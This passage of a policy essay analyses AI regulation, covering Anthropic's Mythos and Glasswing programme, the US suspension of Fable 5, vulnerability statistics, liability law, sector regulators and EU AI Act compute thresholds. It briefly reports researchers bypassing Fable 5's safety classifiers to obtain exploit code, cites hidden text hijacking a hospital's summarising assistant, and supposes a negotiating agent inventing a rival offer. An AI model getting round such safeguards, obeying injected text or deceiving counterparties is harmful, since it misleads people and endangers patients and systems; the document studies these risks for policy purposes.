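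Anthropic may not have decided alone to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, then the White House's chief economic adviser, spoke on 10 April of "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had worked out what to do. Anthropic presented the restriction as its own policy. Both accounts could be true if the company had already decided to wait and then promised the government that it would.

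By June, Project Glasswing had about 50 partners and was adding roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included organisations in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The selection was sensible, but a private company, in consultation with the American government, was deciding which essential services got a head start.

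### General release and an emergency order

Two months after saying it would not release Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which had cyber safeguards, was available to anyone from 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without those safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic applied the same treatment to most biology and chemistry requests, partly because models of this class had beaten specialised protein models at a virus-design task without explicit training for it. The classifiers could not reliably separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, so Anthropic set them to block many harmless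 requests too.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. One underlying model became two systems with different risks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of the model. But Anthropic could build those safeguards for everyone because it controlled access to the model, while a bank or hospital using Fable 5 could not have done so. This is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for rules on developers.

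The general release lasted three days. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to shut off both models for every customer to comply, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

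The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. By that account, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but gained none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. The government's letter did not detail its concern, so its case is hard to assess.

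The government withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

Officials used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, so the order applied to foreign customers regardless of how they planned to use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of such controls on advanced AI models. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear process set by statute. The company also made a voluntary commitment to give designated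 government partners early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic had separately searched over 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

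Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before publication had also barely begun, so the low number of fixes in May was partly to be expected.

The share of findings marked as fixed was still low in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Anthropic had given its own explanation in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), reporting that people had managed to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

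The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and in September the company's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its ledger showed 202. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. But none of these corrections comes close to accounting for the tens of thousands of remaining findings.

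Many of the findings may also matter less than the early announcements suggested. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports. But open-source maintainers gave lower ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings assessed by both as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A later Anthropic scanning service reported 45 findings in curl. Stenberg accepted 41 as real problems but thought them so trivial that he reconsidered taking part.

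Mythos accounts for only a small part of the rise in published software vulnerabilities in 2026. The year's count passed 100,000 in November, more than double the 2025 total. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that a VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI, while flaws credited to Anthropic make up about 0.5% of the year's total. Many people were finding flaws with many different tools, so withholding one model from the public could not have stopped the skill from spreading.

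Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic by November. Across all published flaws, the exploited share stayed near 1.4%, but the total grew so much that more were exploited. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds per month (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

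Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to faster attacks on selected high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. Attackers are likely using AI to study a published patch, work out what it fixes and attack organisations that have not installed it. A patch can therefore temporarily increase the danger to a hospital that is slow to install it, even though it protects those that install it promptly.

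### Where application rules would have applied

Rules on AI applications played no visible part in the warning. The EU's duties for high-risk uses had not yet begun to apply, and searching software for flaws is not on its list of those uses anyway. The EU has separate rules for the most capable models.

Even with the missing entry added, a duty that begins when someone supplies or uses a system for a listed purpose would probably have begun only when the Glasswing partners received the model. Anthropic had by then found thousands of flaws and briefed the government. The duty would also have applied first to companies searching their own software for flaws to repair, and criminals would have ignored it. Computer-misuse law already covered the criminals, but it gives a bank no notice that attacks are about to become easier.

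In April, the useful information was that a model had a new ability, and at first only its developer knew. A duty to report such abilities would therefore have to fall on the developer, whatever triggers it. This supports the gap argument's conclusion that some duties belong upstream, but only for a duty to report. It gives much less support to a power to stop releases. The one time the government used such a power, it cut off every customer over a bypass that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

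Defenders of application rules can fairly reply that the system worked without a new law. Officials knew about Mythos Preview before its release, the banks knew by release day, and no catastrophe followed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally, with cyber scores close to those of the early version of Mythos Preview, and that launch did not cause a catastrophe either. But the April version of Mythos Preview was considerably better at writing exploits, and Anthropic never released it to the public. Nobody can tell how much the lack of a catastrophe was due to that decision and how much to the danger being smaller than Anthropic feared.

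Anthropic also had good reasons to disclose what its model could do. Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", and warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's ability. Companies have less to gain from announcing that their chatbot encourages delusions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and some may release theirs without first informing finance ministries.

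## Whether existing law and sector regulators can close the gap

The gap argument's last premise is that existing law and sector regulators cannot make up the difference in time. They coped with Claude Mythos Preview, but only after Anthropic had told officials what the model could do. "Gap" is too loose a word for testing the premise, because at least five different things can be missing:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
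|---|---|---|
| Definition | No rule describes the use | An AI agent haggling over a tenant's rent invents a rival offer |
| Jurisdiction | No regulator is responsible, or several are | In one conversation, a chatbot advises someone on debts, sleeping pills and a dismissal |
| Visibility | The regulator cannot see the model | A developer changes the model behind a bank's customer service overnight, and the supervisor sees only the bank's records |
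| Timing | The rule arrives after the harm | The EU's ban on nudification apps began eleven months after Grok filled X with sexualised images |
| Leverage | The regulated firm cannot repair a model it rents | Text hidden in a referral letter takes over a hospital's summarising assistant, and only the developer can retrain the model |

Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Penalising the invented offer in court doesn't help the bank's supervisor, and a regulator who knew everything about the hospital's model still couldn't retrain it.

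### General law and liability

Technology-neutral law deals best with the definition gap, because it applies even to uses that nobody has listed. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation.

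Rent negotiation is a harder case for existing law. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that an agent negotiating for someone may serve that person best by lying or withholding information. If a tenant's agent lied to get the landlord to agree, the landlord could probably undo the agreement under English law, even if the tenant honestly believed the false statement. But damages for deceit require a person who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If the agent made it up unprompted, there may be no such person.

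It is hard to hold a developer liable for harm it could not foresee. Wang and colleagues call foreseeability a "bedrock limitation to legal liability". Even when the developer of a foundation model can foresee the field in which people will use it, the model's complexity may make a particular outcome unforeseeable. Courts are also reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable when those tools have many lawful uses. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

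Liability is therefore weakest in the cases that concern the gap argument, because the more surprising a new ability is, the more easily its developer can say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Testing makes this harder to claim. Once Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could write working exploits, it could hardly have called a resulting attack unforeseeable. A developer might therefore test less in the hope of limiting its liability. Negligence law partly guards against this because the standard is what a careful developer should have known, but courts have yet to settle how much testing a careful developer would do.

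Suppose the hospital's hijacked assistant leaves a drug allergy out of a summary and a patient is hurt. Under the American component-parts doctrine, which covers component suppliers, the developer's liability would depend largely on whether the model itself was defective. Hidden text can trick many models, so the developer could argue that this was a known limitation the hospital should have planned for. Product liability normally lets a victim sue everyone in the supply chain and leaves them to divide the damages among themselves. Wang and colleagues expect arguments over who changed what in the model to make such cases longer and more expensive.

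The EU has made these claims easier. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured patient could use these rules, but the hospital could not recover its own losses under them, and they do not cover discrimination. The directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it. A developer would presumably try that defence if the claim concerned a wholly unexpected ability.

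Insurance might make developers more careful before anything goes wrong, because insurers would charge more for risky models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds the idea interesting but doubts that the market could work while insurers have so little loss history from which to set prices. Without insurance, liability can influence developers before harm occurs mainly through the threat of a lawsuit. That threat gives a supervisor no information about the model, and compensating the patient afterward does not fix the AI assistant.

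### Adding uses to the list

Legislators can also close the definition gap by adding uses to the regulated list one at a time. This works for harms they can describe precisely, as they eventually did with nudification apps, but the amendment often comes too late to protect the first victims.

Classifying AI systems as high-risk by their use works badly for agents. Meyers and colleagues note that an agent may move in and out of high-risk tasks as it works. Its legal duties would then keep changing, or the high-risk duties would apply to everything it did. In their paper, which the Brussels think tank CERRE published with support from members including Amazon and Microsoft, they warn that adding broad areas to the high-risk list could in the extreme make most AI systems high-risk. If legislators added negotiation, for example, a shopping assistant that asks for a discount might need the same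 paperwork as a tool that screens job applicants.

Meyers and colleagues read the AI Act, together with the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, as requiring the provider of any AI system, high-risk or not, to tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. On this reading, a provider with reason to believe that its companion chatbot was harming people would have to report it, even though companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the 2019 regulation does not require providers to monitor for such harm, so they may never learn of it.

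### Supervising the supplier

Banking law goes furthest towards closing the visibility and leverage gaps, because banks were outsourcing their computing long before foundation models existed. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself. Not every financial regulator has this power. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, was still asking Congress to give it to the agency that supervises credit unions.

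Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then demand information from the supplier, order an independent review and direct the supplier to act. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and affected customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which began to apply the same month, lets supervisors inspect critical suppliers and make recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make a bank stop using a supplier that ignores those recommendations.

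These powers could also help people outside finance. If several banks rented the same model and supervisors got its developer to repair a weakness, a hospital using that model would probably receive the repair too, because the developer maintains one model for many customers. The powers apply when banks depend heavily on a supplier, so the law can reach a developer without anyone having to describe a use of AI or measure a model. This is already a kind of upstream rule, although it is part of financial law.

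Financial regulators have been slow to apply rules on critical suppliers to AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. In January 2026, a year after the British rules came into force, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and asked it to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

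In November 2025, European supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers, which had 19 companies on it. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which banks can rent other companies' models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A month earlier, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had reported that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

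Designation would also do little about a model whose weights a bank has downloaded. The bank could in principle remove the leverage gap by retraining the model, but only if it employs people who know how.

Hospitals may eventually get something similar. In November 2025 the British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. A year later the bill was still not law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises to pass it and says it will also cover data centres and managed IT providers and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill could help with the text hidden in the referral letter, since that is an attack, but it would not help if the assistant simply wrote a bad summary.

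### The British test

Britain is the best test of a sector-led approach because successive governments chose to rely on existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy of regulating AI at the point of use to 2018. In a white paper of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the government kept that policy and judged that specific rules on foundation models would be premature.

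The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government also planned central support functions, including a team to monitor risks across sectors, identify new ones and help regulators act consistently. These measures were sensible answers to the jurisdiction gap and partly the visibility gap, but they depended on money and staff.

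In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute warned that UK regulators lacked AI expertise, coordination and resources, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In 2024, a House of Lords committee called for "speedier resourcing" of the central support teams and stronger powers for some regulators, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The government offered regulators £10 million to build their skills, which a Commons committee called clearly insufficient. That committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

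A forum of regulators can settle an overlap more easily than it can fill a gap where there is no regulator. Four British regulators, including the communications, data protection and financial authorities, have had a joint forum on digital issues since 2020. In the chatbot conversation from the table, such a forum could help its members agree who deals with the debt advice. A separate regulator is responsible for medicines. Nobody supervises advice about dismissal in the same way, and the person would have to take the employer to a tribunal.

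The government did build up expertise in one place, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began as a taskforce that the government funded with £100 million in 2023. It recruited from leading AI companies, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it "moves as quickly as a tech startup". But AISI had no right to access developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by 2024 it had been unable to get access to some of them for the pre-release testing that was meant to be central to its work.

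AISI's access to models was still voluntary in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will share a model before release, disclose an incident or act when it disagrees with AISI's assessment.

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, the party repeated the plan in its first legislative programme. More than two years later, under a different Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, there was still no bill.

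Ministers' statements in the autumn of 2026 suggested more than one approach to regulation. On 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). Five days later, the government said in a written answer that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

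Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law, because training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to civil claims but is unlikely to be a crime. Even if Narayan were right, the argument would not help a British hospital or bank much, because most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China.

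Two parliamentary committees want legislation. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for protections along the whole supply chain and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists uncertain liability and fragmented regulation as problems with existing law. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee would require both developers and deployers to check for harm.

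*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps, most of which concern developers. Nobody in Britain can compel a developer to give access to its model, have its safety claims independently checked, report incidents or halt a release. More money for sector regulators would not change that, because most of these developers are outside their sectors.

The government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Ten days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded much more worried when he gave evidence to MPs. He quoted a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also said that organisations had reported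 more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Two of them, openness and verification, are about visibility. But he wants international agreement on the principles first, through a "Manchester Compact" planned for the G20 summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before then. He has given no timetable for a British bill, so for now British regulators have to work with roughly the powers they already have.

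The sector-led approach has had some success. Ofcom opened its investigation into X within about two weeks of the surge in Grok images, under an online safety law that needed no list of AI uses. AISI tested Mythos Preview before release, but only because Anthropic agreed. Britain has had since 2023 to give AISI a legal right to test models before release, and has not done so.

### Passing on what testers learn

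Even a well-informed tester can help a hospital only if the hospital receives the information. Meyers and colleagues found several gaps in the AI Act's rules for sharing it. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but they have no specific duty to warn the companies that built products on the model. Those companies and their customers don't have to tell the model's provider about serious incidents either. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have no specific duty to report incidents, including fatal ones.

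The hospital in the example could discover the attack and switch off the assistant without telling the developer. Even if the developer found out, it would not have to warn a bank whose assistant read customers' letters in the same way. The health regulator might learn of the problem without the bank's supervisor hearing of it.

Meyers and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents across all sectors. They cite as precedents the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which gives each flaw a common identifier, and the American aviation authority's system for exchanging safety information. Reports would follow a standard format, and companies would get time to fix a problem before the details became public. Competitors would need clear guidance on what they could share without breaking competition law. Companies in the industry would set up the system, and the European Commission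 would consider stepping in if companies did not.

A database of incidents would help most with faults that have already hurt someone or nearly done so. Mythos Preview's new ability was not an incident when Anthropic found it. American bank regulators' 2021 rule on computer-security incidents has a similar gap. It makes suppliers warn banks about incidents that disrupt their services for four hours or more, which a model does not do merely by becoming better at writing exploits. Meyers and colleagues mention the OECD's distinction between incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could. A database that accepted hazards could cover new abilities, but somebody would have to sort the reports. The software catalogue is not an encouraging precedent, because maintainers have struggled with this year's flood of reports.

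Urgent warnings may need a faster and more private route. The American officials who briefed the heads of large banks about Mythos Preview in April left no written record, according to Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. Shah thinks this left the banks legally exposed. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must respond to warning signs about central risks, listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity risks, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose security is unreasonable given what it knew. If one of those banks were attacked, a court would have to reconstruct what officials had told its chief executive.

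Shah proposes joint guidance from the financial regulators and the government's cybersecurity agency. It would:

- describe the conditions that justify a briefing, such as credible evidence that a model is materially better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws in software that supervised firms use
- say which institutions must attend, including major energy and health care organisations, and require their most senior executives to come in person
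- require officials to send a written summary afterwards, which could stay confidential
- require each institution to pass the summary to its board's risk committee, record its response and update its risk assessments

Officials may prefer to leave no record, because a court could order them to disclose it and the record could limit their choices later. Shah answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of the meeting, which officials cannot correct. That seems right, but the procedure begins only once officials have a technical assessment, and the proposal does not require developers to provide one. The procedure would also reach the largest institutions first, while a small hospital or regional bank might need the warning more.

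The two proposals could fit together. A developer or AISI would report a new ability to a central body, which would tell each regulator what it meant for their sector without circulating instructions for an attack. A financial regulator might then order banks to install certain updates within days, while a health regulator might first check which hospital equipment would stop working after an update. Nobody would have to describe a use of AI in advance. But getting the initial report from a developer is difficult, because a health regulator has no obvious power to make an AI developer report its test results.

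### A new agency, or regulators with more staff

Lorica would by default govern AI applications through existing laws in each sector, but he doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand frontier systems. He would rather rely on independent testers modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. He is warier of private testers that work like credit rating agencies, because banks paid those agencies to rate the banks' own securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

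He is more open to upstream rules than the default suggests. He would also support requiring developers to report serious incidents involving internal models and to monitor their agents for unauthorised activity, and he likes the idea of giving outside evaluators access to models before release. Sector law does not provide for any of these measures.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they govern a new technology with laws written for other purposes, much as hurried fixes to software create "technical debt" that makes later changes harder. One of their examples is the use of export controls to suspend Anthropic's newest models in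 June 2026.

They also count against proposals for the industry to regulate itself along the lines of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA works under nearly a century of securities law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves and supervises what it does. The independent testers Lorica prefers might need similar backing, at least if a developer refused them access.

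Lorica's point about hiring is a better argument against relying on sector regulators alone than against a single agency. If few people can test a frontier model, it makes little sense for the health, water, transport and financial regulators each to compete for them. AISI shows that a government can recruit such people when it gathers them in one place. But the agency Ramzanali and Lenhart describe would do much more than test models, and Congress could spend years arguing about its powers over competition and data. Wang and colleagues also warn that a single framework for all of AI can push aside the experts in each field. Copyright lawyers and experts on biological weapons, for example, have little in common except that both now have to consider AI. A smaller body, with a right to examine models and a duty to inform sector regulators, would avoid some of these problems.

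Whether regulators mainly lack staff or legal powers depends on the sector. British financial regulators had already had a law that could cover AI suppliers for a year when the Treasury Committee complained that nobody had used it, so a new statute was not their most obvious need. Many sector regulators needed more expertise, while AISI had the expertise but no right to use it on an unwilling developer. If the hospital's regulator hired a hundred excellent engineers, they could examine how the hospital used its assistant, but they might still have no right to inspect the model or make its developer fix it.

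The fourth premise is therefore too strong. General law covers many uses that no AI rule describes, and more staff would help regulators respond faster and sort out who is responsible. The premise holds better when regulators need to find out what a new model can do or get a shared model repaired. Outside finance, sector regulators mostly can't do either unless the developer cooperates.

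## Rules triggered by the model: the EU regime and compute thresholds

British officials have to ask a developer for access to a new model, but the European Commission can demand it. The Commission can do so because the AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that apply whatever people use the models for. Legislators added that chapter to the Commission's original proposal, and how they came to do so is a useful test of the argument that rules on uses leave gaps.

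### From a draft about uses to a chapter about models

The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained the bans and the list of high-risk uses, and it required chatbots to disclose that they were machines. A model that could write essays, software and legal letters had no clear place in this scheme until somebody gave it an intended purpose.

National governments noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing their negotiations, proposed an article saying that supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A company that put the system to a regulated use would become the provider and take on the duties. The governments later changed their minds, and their position of 6 December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways. OpenAI had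 released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to have much influence on the text.

In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and wanted developers of foundation models to assess risks, test their models and register them in an EU database, regardless of use. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model can't inspect the training data or correct the model's faults, so it couldn't fully meet its duties if the rules covered only the tool.

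In November 2023, late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, and that the Act should not single out a technology. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were competing with much richer American firms. Supporters of binding rules replied that voluntary promises would be unenforceable, and that light duties on developers would leave the cost of compliance to the smaller European firms that used their models.

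That December, negotiators agreed that all providers of general-purpose models would have some duties and that providers of the most capable models would have more. The new rules did not fit the existing structure, so drafters inserted them as a separate "Title VIIIA", which Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces. France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation, but the final Act lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they comply.

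This history supports the gap argument's first premise, since legislators who began with a list of uses concluded that the list was not enough. It supports the claim about surprise less strongly. The governments had discussed general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT appeared, and they added the model rules largely because of harms they feared rather than harms they had seen.

The delay is better evidence for regulating the models themselves. The Commission could not enforce the model rules until August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The rules now cover any new model that meets the trigger, without new legislation.

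### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that a precise list of the required capabilities and tasks is not feasible, which is much the same difficulty that critics find in lists of uses. Companies need something easier to check, so the Commission uses a rough test instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

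The definition can override the test in either direction. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech is outside the rules because it does one narrow job. Models that only play chess or predict the weather are also outside, which partly answers Wang and colleagues' worry about covering a harmless climate model. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is covered if it is unusually general.

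The Act sets a higher threshold for models "with systemic risk", which have extra duties. Systemic risk means risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The law therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, and a provider can dispute the presumption.

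A developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The formula gives these results:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
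|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP | No, but probably general-purpose |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the line at about 111 billion parameters. The models in the bottom three rows would probably have similar abilities, but the presumption does not apply to one of them. A developer could also stay below the line by training on slightly less text.

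A model's total size can be a misleading guide to its training compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Moonshot's Kimi K2, on which the company built Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

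A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The provider can argue from the model's capabilities that the presumption is wrong, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, data, training computation, test results and autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

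Designation can start with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can send an alert, and the Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model or designate it.

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes the compute threshold as an initial figure, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with measures of capability. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the consolidated text of July 2026.

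### What providers must do

Article 53 sets the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

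Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce any systemic risks, and protect the model against theft. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these short provisions into a procedure. A company that signs it identifies the systemic risks its model might pose and decides in advance how much risk would be unacceptable. It then tests the model and compares the results with those limits. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the company can put the model on the EU market only if it judges the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company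 that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

These duties cover information that a hospital or bank could not get by examining its own use of a model. But the provider writes the risk assessment, chooses many of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge that decision, but it does not approve models before release the way a medicines regulator approves drugs.

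### Companies that modify a model

A company that retrains someone else's model may have to comply too. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether Cursor counts as the provider of Composer 2 would therefore depend on how much computation it used for training compared with Moonshot.

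The one-third rule spares the thousands of businesses that lightly fine-tune a model for their own work, but it can miss large gains in ability. V3 took nearly 2.8 million chip-hours to train. DeepSeek reports that turning it into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 more, or about 5% of the original training. That extra training produced R1's large gain on the running-total task described earlier. DeepSeek was responsible for both models because it made both, but if another company had made R1 from V3's published weights, the rule would probably not have covered that company.

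Lowering the fraction to a twentieth would cover work like R1's, but also a lot of routine fine-tuning. Measuring how much a modification improved the model would fit the rule's purpose better, but someone would have to test both versions, and a small company might find that harder than adding up the compute it used.

### What training computation leaves out

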